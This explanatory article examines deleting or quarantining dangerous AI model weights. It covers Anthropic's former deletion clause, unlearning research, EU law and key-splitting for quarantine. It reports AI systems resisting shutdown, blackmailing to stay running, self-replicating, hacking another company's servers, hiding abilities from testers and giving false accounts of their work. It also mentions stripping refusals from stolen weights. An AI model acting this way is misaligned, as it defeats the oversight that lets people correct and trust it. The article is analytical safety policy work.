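# Deleting trained model weights as a last-resort response to AI risk

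## What it means to delete a trained model

Deleting a trained AI model means making every copy of its weights unrecoverable. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and with suitable software they are enough to run the model. A company that finds it has trained a model too dangerous to keep can therefore, in principle, get rid of it by destroying every file that stores the weights. This goes further than switching the model off, which leaves the files in place and is easy to reverse.

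### Weights, checkpoints and file size

A language model is a very long calculation. The software converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines weights as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. The largest models now have trillions of parameters.

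The weights are random at the start of training. The training software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Later stages of training use other signals, such as people's ratings of answers or success at a task, but they also make small changes to the same weights.

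Hardware fails during long training runs, so developers save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment, often with the extra data needed to resume training from there. Developers also spread a frontier model over many processors and keep many instances of the weights running at once. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, that ordinary training therefore creates many copies of a model before anyone has used it. A checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as capable as the finished model, so deletion has to cover checkpoints too.

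Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took 246 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, first by multiplying the processor-hours by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, and then by adding the wear on purchased hardware to the electricity bill. Both methods give $490 million, but their agreement is limited support for the estimate because both use the same count of processor-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from xAI's often vague public statements. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Companies seldom publish such figures, so larger runs may well exist.

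The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

A trained model's weights take up little storage space. Barnett gives a figure of around 1 terabyte for the top open models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's newer *Kimi K3* is larger, with 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish their models. That is a little over half a byte per weight, so Moonshot evidently stores most of them in a compressed form. At two bytes per weight, a common format in training, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes, which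 still fits on a disk or two. Developers of closed models, whose weights are kept private, generally do not publish file sizes, so the open models are the best public guide.

A model's file size depends on how many weights it has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Training overwrites the same weights repeatedly, so a run ten times as long costs about ten times as much but leaves a file of the same size. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a single cluster of a few to run, so a small group can use a copy that one person has carried out of a building.

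### The dangers that deletion is meant to end

A developer might want to delete a model because someone could steal the weights, people with access could misuse the model, or the model itself could act harmfully. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed all three among the risks it described to investors in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

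Anthropic named nation-states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders as possible thieves, including people who might take a job under a false identity and employees who might be pressured to share data. Stolen weights are worse than a stolen password because most of the developer's safeguards are not part of the weights. A closed model runs on the company's own computers, where the company can watch for abuse and ban accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can also remove the refusals that training put in, a procedure called "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models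 are "effectively meaningless". A thief with the weights of a closed model is in much the same position as the user of an open one. Deleting the weights prevents their theft, provided that nobody has already stolen them.

A model can be misused without being stolen. Anthropic warns in a filing that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks. Lord Booth-Smith, who heads the company's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told British MPs that its Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that help with biological or chemical weapons could cause real harm, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Deletion is a drastic response to this danger, because a company can withdraw a model from its customers without destroying anything. But deletion also protects against people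 whom a withdrawal does not cut off, namely the company's own staff and any later management or government that decides to bring the model back.

The remaining danger is that the model does harm without anyone directing it to. Anthropic told investors that models might resist shutdown, blackmail people to stay in operation, or gain access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks on computers, did the last of these in July 2026 when they hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Barnett also considers autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model obtains computing power, copies its own weights to new servers and adapts to attempts to shut it down. A developer could prevent this by deleting the model before it copies itself, but deleting the company's own copies afterwards would leave the escaped ones running.

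A model may be a candidate for deletion even if it can't cause catastrophic harm directly. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems includes those that could cause such harm, those that could substantially help to build such a system, and those that someone could modify to do either. A model that automates AI research could qualify even if it looks harmless in everyday use. Barnett expects strong incentives to build one, partly because its danger is less apparent, and the same incentives would presumably discourage people from destroying it.

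Deletion is useful almost only for closed models, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published. If Moonshot erased every file it owns, Kimi K3 would still be on the disks of everyone who had downloaded it.

### Withdrawal, quarantine and unlearning

Companies usually respond to a worrying model with measures short of deletion. De-deployment means withdrawing a model from use while keeping its weights. Quarantine means keeping the weights under strict isolation and allowing only approved study or no use at all. Both can be reversed, but the weights still exist and could be stolen. De-deployment alone does nothing to prevent this, while quarantine makes theft harder only as long as the isolation holds, which may have to be many years.

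A developer can also withhold a model before its release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become worse in two respects. It sometimes gave users false accounts of what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later cited the decision to MPs as evidence that the company takes safety seriously, LBC reports. A company that cancels a release still has the model and can study it, train it further or use it internally.

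Even earlier, a developer can delay training, before there are any weights to delete. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Barnett thinks governments should focus on this stage, since an untrained model has no files to find.

Unlearning changes the weights themselves. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as altering a model so that it no longer retains or shows any of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour in a set of examples the developer has collected, while its performance on everything else stays the same. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by shifting each weight in the direction that makes the model's predictions on those examples worse. If unlearning worked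 reliably, a developer could remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons and keep the rest, and the case for deletion would be much weaker.

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can serve this purpose. A model may rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge that it retains, since removing its knowledge of one chemical synthesis leaves its general knowledge of chemistry in place. Several research groups have also restored unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning the model, or briefly training it further on a few examples. If the problem is how the model behaves, there may be no separate piece of knowledge to remove. Barez and colleagues think unlearning is most promising in privacy law, where the target is a set of particular records.

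Routine compression can restore some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six unlearning methods to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They then compressed the altered models by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, so that it took up 4 bits instead of 16. People routinely do this to make models cheaper to run, with no intention of recovering anything. Some of the hazardous knowledge came back with every method that used plain gradient updates. Accuracy rose modestly, by 6 to 7 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, though its abstract gives a maximum of 5. The paper also cites work from the 2025 ICLR conference that found recovery of up to 83 per cent.

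The cause lies in the size of the changes. Gradient methods spread their effect over all 8 billion weights, and the developer can tolerate only so much damage to the knowledge that the model is supposed to keep. Sadhu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the acceptable damage is ε and the method changes n weights, no weight can typically move by more than

√(2ε / nF),

where F measures how sensitive the retained knowledge is to those weights. With ε at 0.02, n at 8 billion and F around 1, the limit is about 2.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The narrowest gap between rounding levels is about 8.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, some 380 times as wide. Rounding therefore sends nearly every weight to the level it would have reached had nobody tried to unlearn anything.

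The effects of other methods survived compression, but mostly because they were so small to begin with. Across a larger set of experiments, these methods lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by an average of 1.6 points. When the researchers applied them more strongly, the models' scores on general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing.

Sadhu and colleagues say their own method, MANSU, fixes this problem. It confines the changes to about 3 per cent of the weights, the part of the network that they identify as responsible for the hazardous answers, and makes each change large enough to cross a rounding boundary. They report that compression then lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 4 points instead of raising it. The result may hold up, but so far it comes from a preprint in which they tested their own method, and the main results are from models several hundred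 times smaller than Kimi K3. Routine rounding is also a much weaker test than deliberate retraining by someone who has stolen the model.

Even perfect unlearning would produce a new set of weights and leave the old set unchanged. A developer that removes the dangerous knowledge but keeps an earlier checkpoint still has the dangerous model until it deletes that checkpoint.

### The question in four parts

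Quarantining a dangerous model might be enough, and deleting it would destroy a very expensive asset along with any chance to study it. A commitment to delete would most naturally appear in a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's published set of rules for severe risks from its most capable models. The law may also affect the decision, since a dangerous model can be evidence.

To delete a trained model, a company has to find every copy of its weights and erase them all beyond recovery. It may not be able to do this, because copies begin to multiply during training and may end up on machines that belong to other organisations.

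A government or rival that hears that a model has been deleted has to decide whether to believe it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Deleting the weights may not remove the danger permanently, because the company still has its code, its data and the people who built the model. If final training runs account for only about a tenth of research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, then most of the spending went on finding out what works, and the company keeps that knowledge after the weights are gone.

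## What safety policies have promised about deletion

From October 2024 to February 2026, one sentence in Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to deleting a model's weights if it could not store them securely enough. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy. Other large developers have mostly promised to pause, restrict or stop work on a dangerous model, which leaves the weights in existence.

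### How Anthropic's deletion clause worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain the commitment. It was based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If testing could not show that a model was well short of a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

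A model that crossed either of these thresholds needed safeguards at AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard addressed misuse by customers and staff, through measures such as refusals and monitoring. The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect the weights from most thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It did not cover state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, or the ten or so non-state groups with similar resources.

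Section 6.2 of the policy covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic had them ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could first approve interim measures. These had to be faster or simpler to set up than the full standard but give the same level of assurance. To prevent misuse, Anthropic might block some of the model's responses, switch to a weaker model for certain subjects or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else, effectively quarantining them.

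If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would impose "stronger restrictions". It would withdraw a model that it could not deploy safely and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the original model back once that model met the deployment standard. For a model that it could not store safely, Anthropic promised, "we will delete model weights".

Anthropic also would not train another model of equal or greater capability until it had met the security standard. It planned to enforce this by comparing models on effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing. Without this rule, the company could have deleted an insecure model and trained an equally capable one a few months later.

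The trigger for deletion was therefore insecure storage. The clause would not have covered a model just because it deceived its users or broke into other companies' computers. Anthropic dealt with harmful goals separately. Once a model reached the research threshold, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from such goals to an acceptable level, but section 6.2 did not provide for deletion if the case failed. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks and had promised only to keep assessing them.

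This division has some logic, since withdrawing a model does not prevent its theft. But it depends on the company keeping the model withdrawn, and Anthropic could have kept the weights of a well-guarded model indefinitely, even if the model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic expected deletion to be rare, and its policy made it very unlikely, because the company would have deleted weights only after concluding that even a network with no outside connection was not secure enough. A big company can easily move a few terabytes of weights to such a network. The clause may have been more useful as an incentive, since a company that could lose an expensive model has good reason to prepare its security in advance.

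Anthropic also made deletion less likely in version 2.2 by loosening the security standard, without changing the deletion clause. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the standard. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that large-scale weapons misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's refusals on almost any subject, than from theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. Anthropic may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet, and deletion applied only if Anthropic failed to meet it.

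### What the clause left undefined

Anthropic did not say who would decide that interim measures had failed, or who would order the deletion. Presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have done both, since they made the final decisions about safeguards and resolved any ambiguity in the policy. They had to share their plans for interim measures with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy, but Section 6.2 did not require them to do the same for deletion.

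It was also unclear which copies Anthropic would delete. "Model weights" could mean only the finished model, or also every checkpoint, backup and derivative model. The policy committed Anthropic to documenting how models on a partner's systems would meet its standards, but the deletion clause did not mention partners' copies. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have deleted the finished model and kept a checkpoint from the last week of training.

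Anthropic set no deadline. It said that it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk while it lacked the proper safeguards, which could mean hours or months. During that time the model would have remained in storage that Anthropic considered inadequate.

Anthropic also did not say how it would erase the files or prove that it had done so. It planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its main procedures, not judge the results. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections, so some officials would have known that such a model existed. It planned exercises for emergencies such as a pause in training, a security incident involving the weights and a severe jailbreak. Its examples did not include deletion, which would need rehearsal at least as much as a pause does.

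The clause referred only to models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had also set higher capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. It expected models that reached these thresholds to need ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against theft by states, but it had not worked out the details. The policy therefore had no explicit rule for a model whose weights were protected from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service, even though such a model would be a stronger candidate for deletion than any the clause clearly covered.

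A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and invest in making the case for regulation to the US government. The footnote covered the Required Safeguards in general, so Anthropic could have used it to remove the conditions for deletion as well.

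### From an option to a commitment

Anthropic's policy first presented deletion as an option for executives to consider. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) planned to test its models during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to stop training before any model became too capable for the company's protections. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous.

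These numbers were meant to ensure that a test would catch a model before it reached the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoids setting off the warning at one test can grow by a factor of at most 4 before the next, and the dangerous level is 6 times the warning level. The next test therefore catches the model while it is still below the dangerous level by a factor of at least 6/4, or 1.5.

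If a model nevertheless passed the next safety level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then meet to decide "whether the level of danger merits deletion of the weights". Afterwards they would investigate what went wrong and revise the policy.

The sixfold buffer proved less dependable than it appeared. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Some other tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but such lapses could let a model exceed a safety level unnoticed, so it was sensible to plan for that.

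In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic turned the option to delete into a commitment, with wording it later used again in version 2.2. The new rule was firmer but narrower. In 2023, executives could consider any danger that came from merely possessing a model, and Anthropic's examples included both theft and a model escaping by itself during internal use. From 2024, Anthropic had to delete the weights, but only if it could not secure them against the thieves listed in the standard. The 2023 rule would therefore have been a better fit for a model that was well protected from outsiders but could escape by copying itself.

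### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no deletion clause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt stronger security, roughly at the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

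Much of the policy now concerns disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report describing the remaining risk from its models and explaining whether their benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If their argument relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models are already creating much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. A report could show that a model's storage is inadequate, but the policy no longer specifies what should then happen to the weights.

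Anthropic's firmest remaining commitments are to delay work under certain conditions. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them. These commitments are a poor substitute for deletion, because delaying the next model does not protect the weights of one that already exists.

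Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the clause. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations its commitments do not cover. The company is presumably also free to delete a model, subject to any legal duty to keep records, but it could do so before it had any policy.

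Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, whose abilities are hard to predict. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) presented the changes as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

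The collective action argument supports dropping a promise to pause more strongly than dropping a promise to delete. If a rival has an equally dangerous model with equally poor security, deleting Anthropic's copy leaves thieves with another target, and much of the danger remains. If no rival has such a model, deletion removes the immediate danger whatever the others are doing. Anthropic could have retained the deletion clause for this case, as it retained a promise to delay when it is in the lead. It may have considered the clause redundant, since it already had ASL-3 protections and had always expected to avoid deletion.

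Critics focused on the broader retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with openly announcing that it would drop its earlier promises. But he argues that people had relied on them, and that breaking them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future. His main example is the promise not to scale up models to a dangerous level without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

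In a second post Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". It depends on arguments that Anthropic judges for itself, and the company can change the text at any time. Anthropic could also change version 2.2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose an amendment, and the board could approve it after consulting the trust, so the company could have released itself from its duty to delete a model. Anthropic had said since 2023 that the policy would evolve. Still, it had to publish each change before it took effect, and the reaction to version 3.0 showed that a company draws criticism when it publicly abandons a definite promise. Anthropic can now quietly decide against deletion without drawing that criticism.

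### Other developers and an early proposal

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected passages about halting work from twelve developers' policies. Anthropic's included a deletion clause, then still in force, while the other companies committed to pausing, restricting or stopping work. The excerpts suggest that deletion was never a standard commitment in the industry, although the others' full policies may mention it and developers revise these documents often.

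The policies that the other large developers published in 2025 differ mainly in what the developer would stop. OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework to halting further development of a model that reached its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Meta said in its Frontier AI Framework that it would stop developing a model with critical risk and limit access to a small number of experts, with protections against theft, which is close to quarantine. xAI's plan included temporarily shutting down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Google DeepMind set recommended security levels for the weights and made release depend on a reviewed argument that the model was safe.

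In each case the model still exists, and the developer has to keep protecting it. This is understandable from a company's point of view, because tests for dangerous abilities can give false alarms. A company can undo a pause when it discovers a false alarm, but if it has deleted the weights, it has to pay for the training again.

An early research proposal, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), did include destroying models as an option. It adapted incident response methods from cybersecurity to models that prove dangerous after release. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people use a model, remove some of its features or prohibit certain applications. The most drastic response was to shut the model down, taking it off the market entirely and potentially destroying it and its associated components.

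The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues is useful mainly for its emphasis on preparation. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain teams and plans for emergencies, and agree with customers in advance that they may restrict or withdraw a service. A hospital or bank that has built its systems on a model may be harmed if the model suddenly becomes unavailable, and a developer that has not planned for this will be reluctant to act. Deletion requires the same preparation, and the developer also needs to know in advance where all the copies are. The proposal does not cover models with public weights.

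### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recalling one as having it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Neither requires deletion. These definitions cover AI systems, the products that companies build on models, but the words presumably have a similar meaning for models. Recall works well for a faulty car seat because the manufacturer has no further use for it, but after a model is recalled, the company still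 has the weights and knows how to run it.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take suitable measures, such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, or adding safeguards and assessing it again. The Code mentions deletion in its section on security, which requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they either publish or securely delete them. This gives companies a modest incentive to delete a model, since they would no longer have to pay to guard it, but they can choose to keep guarding it instead.

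The EU's general product rules may contain a stronger power. Regulation 2019/1020, on market surveillance, lets authorities require that a product be destroyed or made inoperable, and the AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems. Lawmakers evidently had physical goods in mind, and it is uncertain whether an authority could use this power to make a developer erase the weights behind an AI system. No such order appears to have been made public.

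### What companies have done in practice

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it deleted a model on safety grounds. A company could have done so secretly, and developers routinely discard old checkpoints to save space, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that any particular weights still exist. But there is no public sign that Anthropic's deletion clause was ever triggered. Mowshowitz counts the introduction of ASL-3 safeguards among the policy's achievements, and a model that met the security standard did not have to be deleted. Anthropic has also pledged to preserve the weights of the models it releases.

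OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a clearer guide to what a developer does with a model it considers unsafe to release. OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had become less truthful about its own work and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. It reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the set of weights produced by the first and usually most expensive stage of training. If the faults arose in the later stages, which shape how the model behaves, OpenAI could repeat those stages from the base model without paying for the whole run again.

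Anthropic's old clause would not have required deletion here either, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour, not the security of its weights. Keeping the base model was reasonable if its abilities were no more dangerous than those of the models OpenAI already had in use. Keeping it would be harder to defend if the abilities themselves were dangerous, because they come largely from the first stage of training and would remain in the weights OpenAI kept.

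Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, "to hold it back when something looks wrong".

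## Choosing between deletion and quarantine

A developer that withdraws a dangerous model has to choose between deleting its weights and quarantining them. The choice depends mostly on how well the developer can guard the weights and whether someone else is about to build an equivalent model.

### The case for deletion

The main argument for deletion is that thieves can steal stored weights, and the developer can't get them back. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines Anthropic releasing a model and later discovering that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. He thinks that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because a thief, the model itself or a related AI system could copy them out. The scenario is plausible because, as Häggström notes, people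 have repeatedly found new abilities in models months after release, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing.

Isolating the weights doesn't rule out theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing staff, placing a spy among job applicants and getting malicious software onto a disconnected network. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

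Deletion also binds the developer's future managers. A quarantine depends on people keeping a promise for years, even after some of those who made it have left. A new chief executive, or a government at war, may see a guarded model as a valuable asset that nobody is using. Anthropic dropped its commitment to delete weights after 16 months, and there is no obvious reason why a commitment to keep a model locked up would last longer. Giving outsiders a veto over access would restrain new managers, but it might not restrain a government that can compel people to cooperate.

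Quarantine also means paying to guard the weights. The disks are cheap, but RAND's benchmark for resisting most state hackers includes a security team of about 100 people. At $400,000 per person, a figure made up for illustration, the team would cost $40 million a year. Most frontier developers need such a team anyway to protect the models they are using, so guarding one more set of weights may add little cost. The added cost would be much larger for a company that was closing down or leaving the field.

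### The case for quarantine

A dangerous model may be the best available evidence of how the danger arose. Suppose a model has learned to deceive its testers. Researchers could test its checkpoints in sequence, find when the deception began, and examine the training data from that period. They could also use the model to test a lie detector, since a detector that works on models deliberately trained to lie may fail on one that learned to lie by itself, and there are few other ways to check.

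The developer could keep some of this value without keeping the finished model. It could save the training records and test transcripts, or an early checkpoint that already shows the deception but is too weak to do much harm. Such a checkpoint may not exist, because deception may appear only in a capable model. The value of studying the weights also depends on the type of danger. If a model is dangerous because it knows a lot about pathogens, the cause is fairly clear, and the developer can learn much less by keeping it. That makes it a better candidate for deletion than a model that behaves in ways nobody understands.

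The weights may also be evidence in an investigation or lawsuit, in which case the law may forbid the developer to destroy them.

Deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have misjudged the danger. Retraining would probably produce a slightly different model, because large training runs are hard to repeat exactly. If the original had an unexplained fault, the replacement might not have it. Governments have faced a similar choice for decades over the last stocks of smallpox virus. The possibility of a mistake is mainly a reason to wait until the developer has checked its results, and this reason weakens with each year of checking.

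Quarantine may also make people more willing to raise an alarm, because temporary isolation is easier to ask for than deletion. An engineer who suspects that a model is dangerous might hesitate to report it if the report could lead to deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Deletion may achieve less for a rival government than it seems to, because outsiders may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore recommends that governments monitor the computers on which the developer runs models and watch for weights leaving the company. They would have to do this whether or not the developer had deleted the model.

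Inspectors can at least examine a quarantined copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that special hardware for holding weights could help countries verify one another's commitments about who may use a model, but warns that such hardware is not a complete solution. Even if inspectors confirm that a developer is guarding one sealed copy, they can't tell from it whether other copies exist.

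### How a quarantine would work

To quarantine a model, the developer would first encrypt the weights and move them to a computer that has never had a network connection. It would then have to find and erase all the other copies, because a thief will choose the least protected one. So quarantine involves nearly all the work of deletion, but the developer keeps one copy.

If the developer encrypts the weights, it has to guard a short key instead of several terabytes of data. It can split the key so that nobody can use it alone. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people each hold a share, and any three of them can rebuild the key, but two together learn nothing about it.

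The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve and two do not. Take a toy key, the number 7. The developer chooses two more numbers at random, say 1 and 5, and writes

f(x) = 7 + x + 5x².

It calculates f(1) to f(5), divides each result by 17 and gives each holder one of the remainders, which are 13, 12, 4, 6 and 1. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 13 − 3 × 12 + 4 = 7. The first two can't, because for every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one curve of this kind fits their two shares. A real key is a 256-bit number, and the developer would replace 17 with a prime larger than any possible key.

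The developer might give two shares to its own executives and the others to a government safety institute, a university and a law firm. Those executives could then not decrypt the model without an outside holder's agreement. If two shares are lost, the remaining holders can still rebuild the key. If any three holders destroy their shares, nobody can read the weights again unless someone has kept the whole key or an unencrypted copy. The scheme is most vulnerable when three holders combine their shares, because whoever controls the computer they use could save the key. They should combine them inside a tamper-resistant device.

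The benefit of splitting the key depends on how independent the holders are. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of obtaining any given share, by hacking, bribery or threats. If these chances are independent, the thief has only about a 0.12 per cent chance of getting three or more of the five shares. If all five holders work for the same company and keep their shares on its network, one break-in might expose every share, and the chance could be close to 5 per cent.

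Researchers would submit each experiment on the model for approval. They would work inside the isolated facility, without phones or laptops, and would take out only results that a reviewer had checked. The review has to cover ordinary text, since instructions for a weapon are short and someone could use a large collection of the model's answers to train another model to imitate it.

The facility can also limit how fast data leaves. For weights that need protection from state hackers, RAND suggests a physical limit on outgoing data, such as 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a model of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, that is 78 gigabytes a year, or about 2.5 kilobytes a second. This is enough for several hundred words of text a second, but a thief would need 20 years to send out the whole file. Compression would shorten this, so the limit should probably be lower. Some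 of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive. The disruption would matter much less in a quarantine, which serves a few researchers instead of millions of customers.

RAND also recommends running a program inside the facility that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If it succeeds, the staff know the isolation has failed.

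Each experiment adds some risk, because someone has to decrypt the weights and more people come into contact with them. Quarantine is safest if nobody decrypts the weights, but then nobody learns anything from them. A developer that plans no experiments lacks the best reason to choose quarantine over deletion.

For this reason, a quarantine should have a review date. A commenter on Häggström's post suggested that safety researchers could study a dangerous model in an offline facility until a fixed date for its permanent deletion. The rules could allow an extension if, say, four of the five key holders agree that there is more to learn. Otherwise, the developer would delete the model. If the default were to keep the model, the developer could end up storing it for decades simply because nobody had made a decision.

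### Which thieves secure storage can stop

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each level should resist. It drew on the published literature, records of real attacks and interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical storage |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted files in an ordinary cloud data centre, with a log of who opens them |
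| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Servers only, never laptops, with the keys in a separate management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders | Dedicated devices, with software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | A physically separate system with hardware limits on outgoing data |
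| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network that nobody may approach unsupervised |

Each level includes the protections of those below it. The number of independent defences rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that the weights remain safe if some fail.

SL3 is close to the standard in Anthropic's old deletion clause. Quarantine at that level could be acceptable if the main danger is that amateurs might use the model to build weapons, since major states already have their own experts. It would be a poor choice for a model that could automate AI research or cyberattacks, because states would be among those most motivated to steal it.

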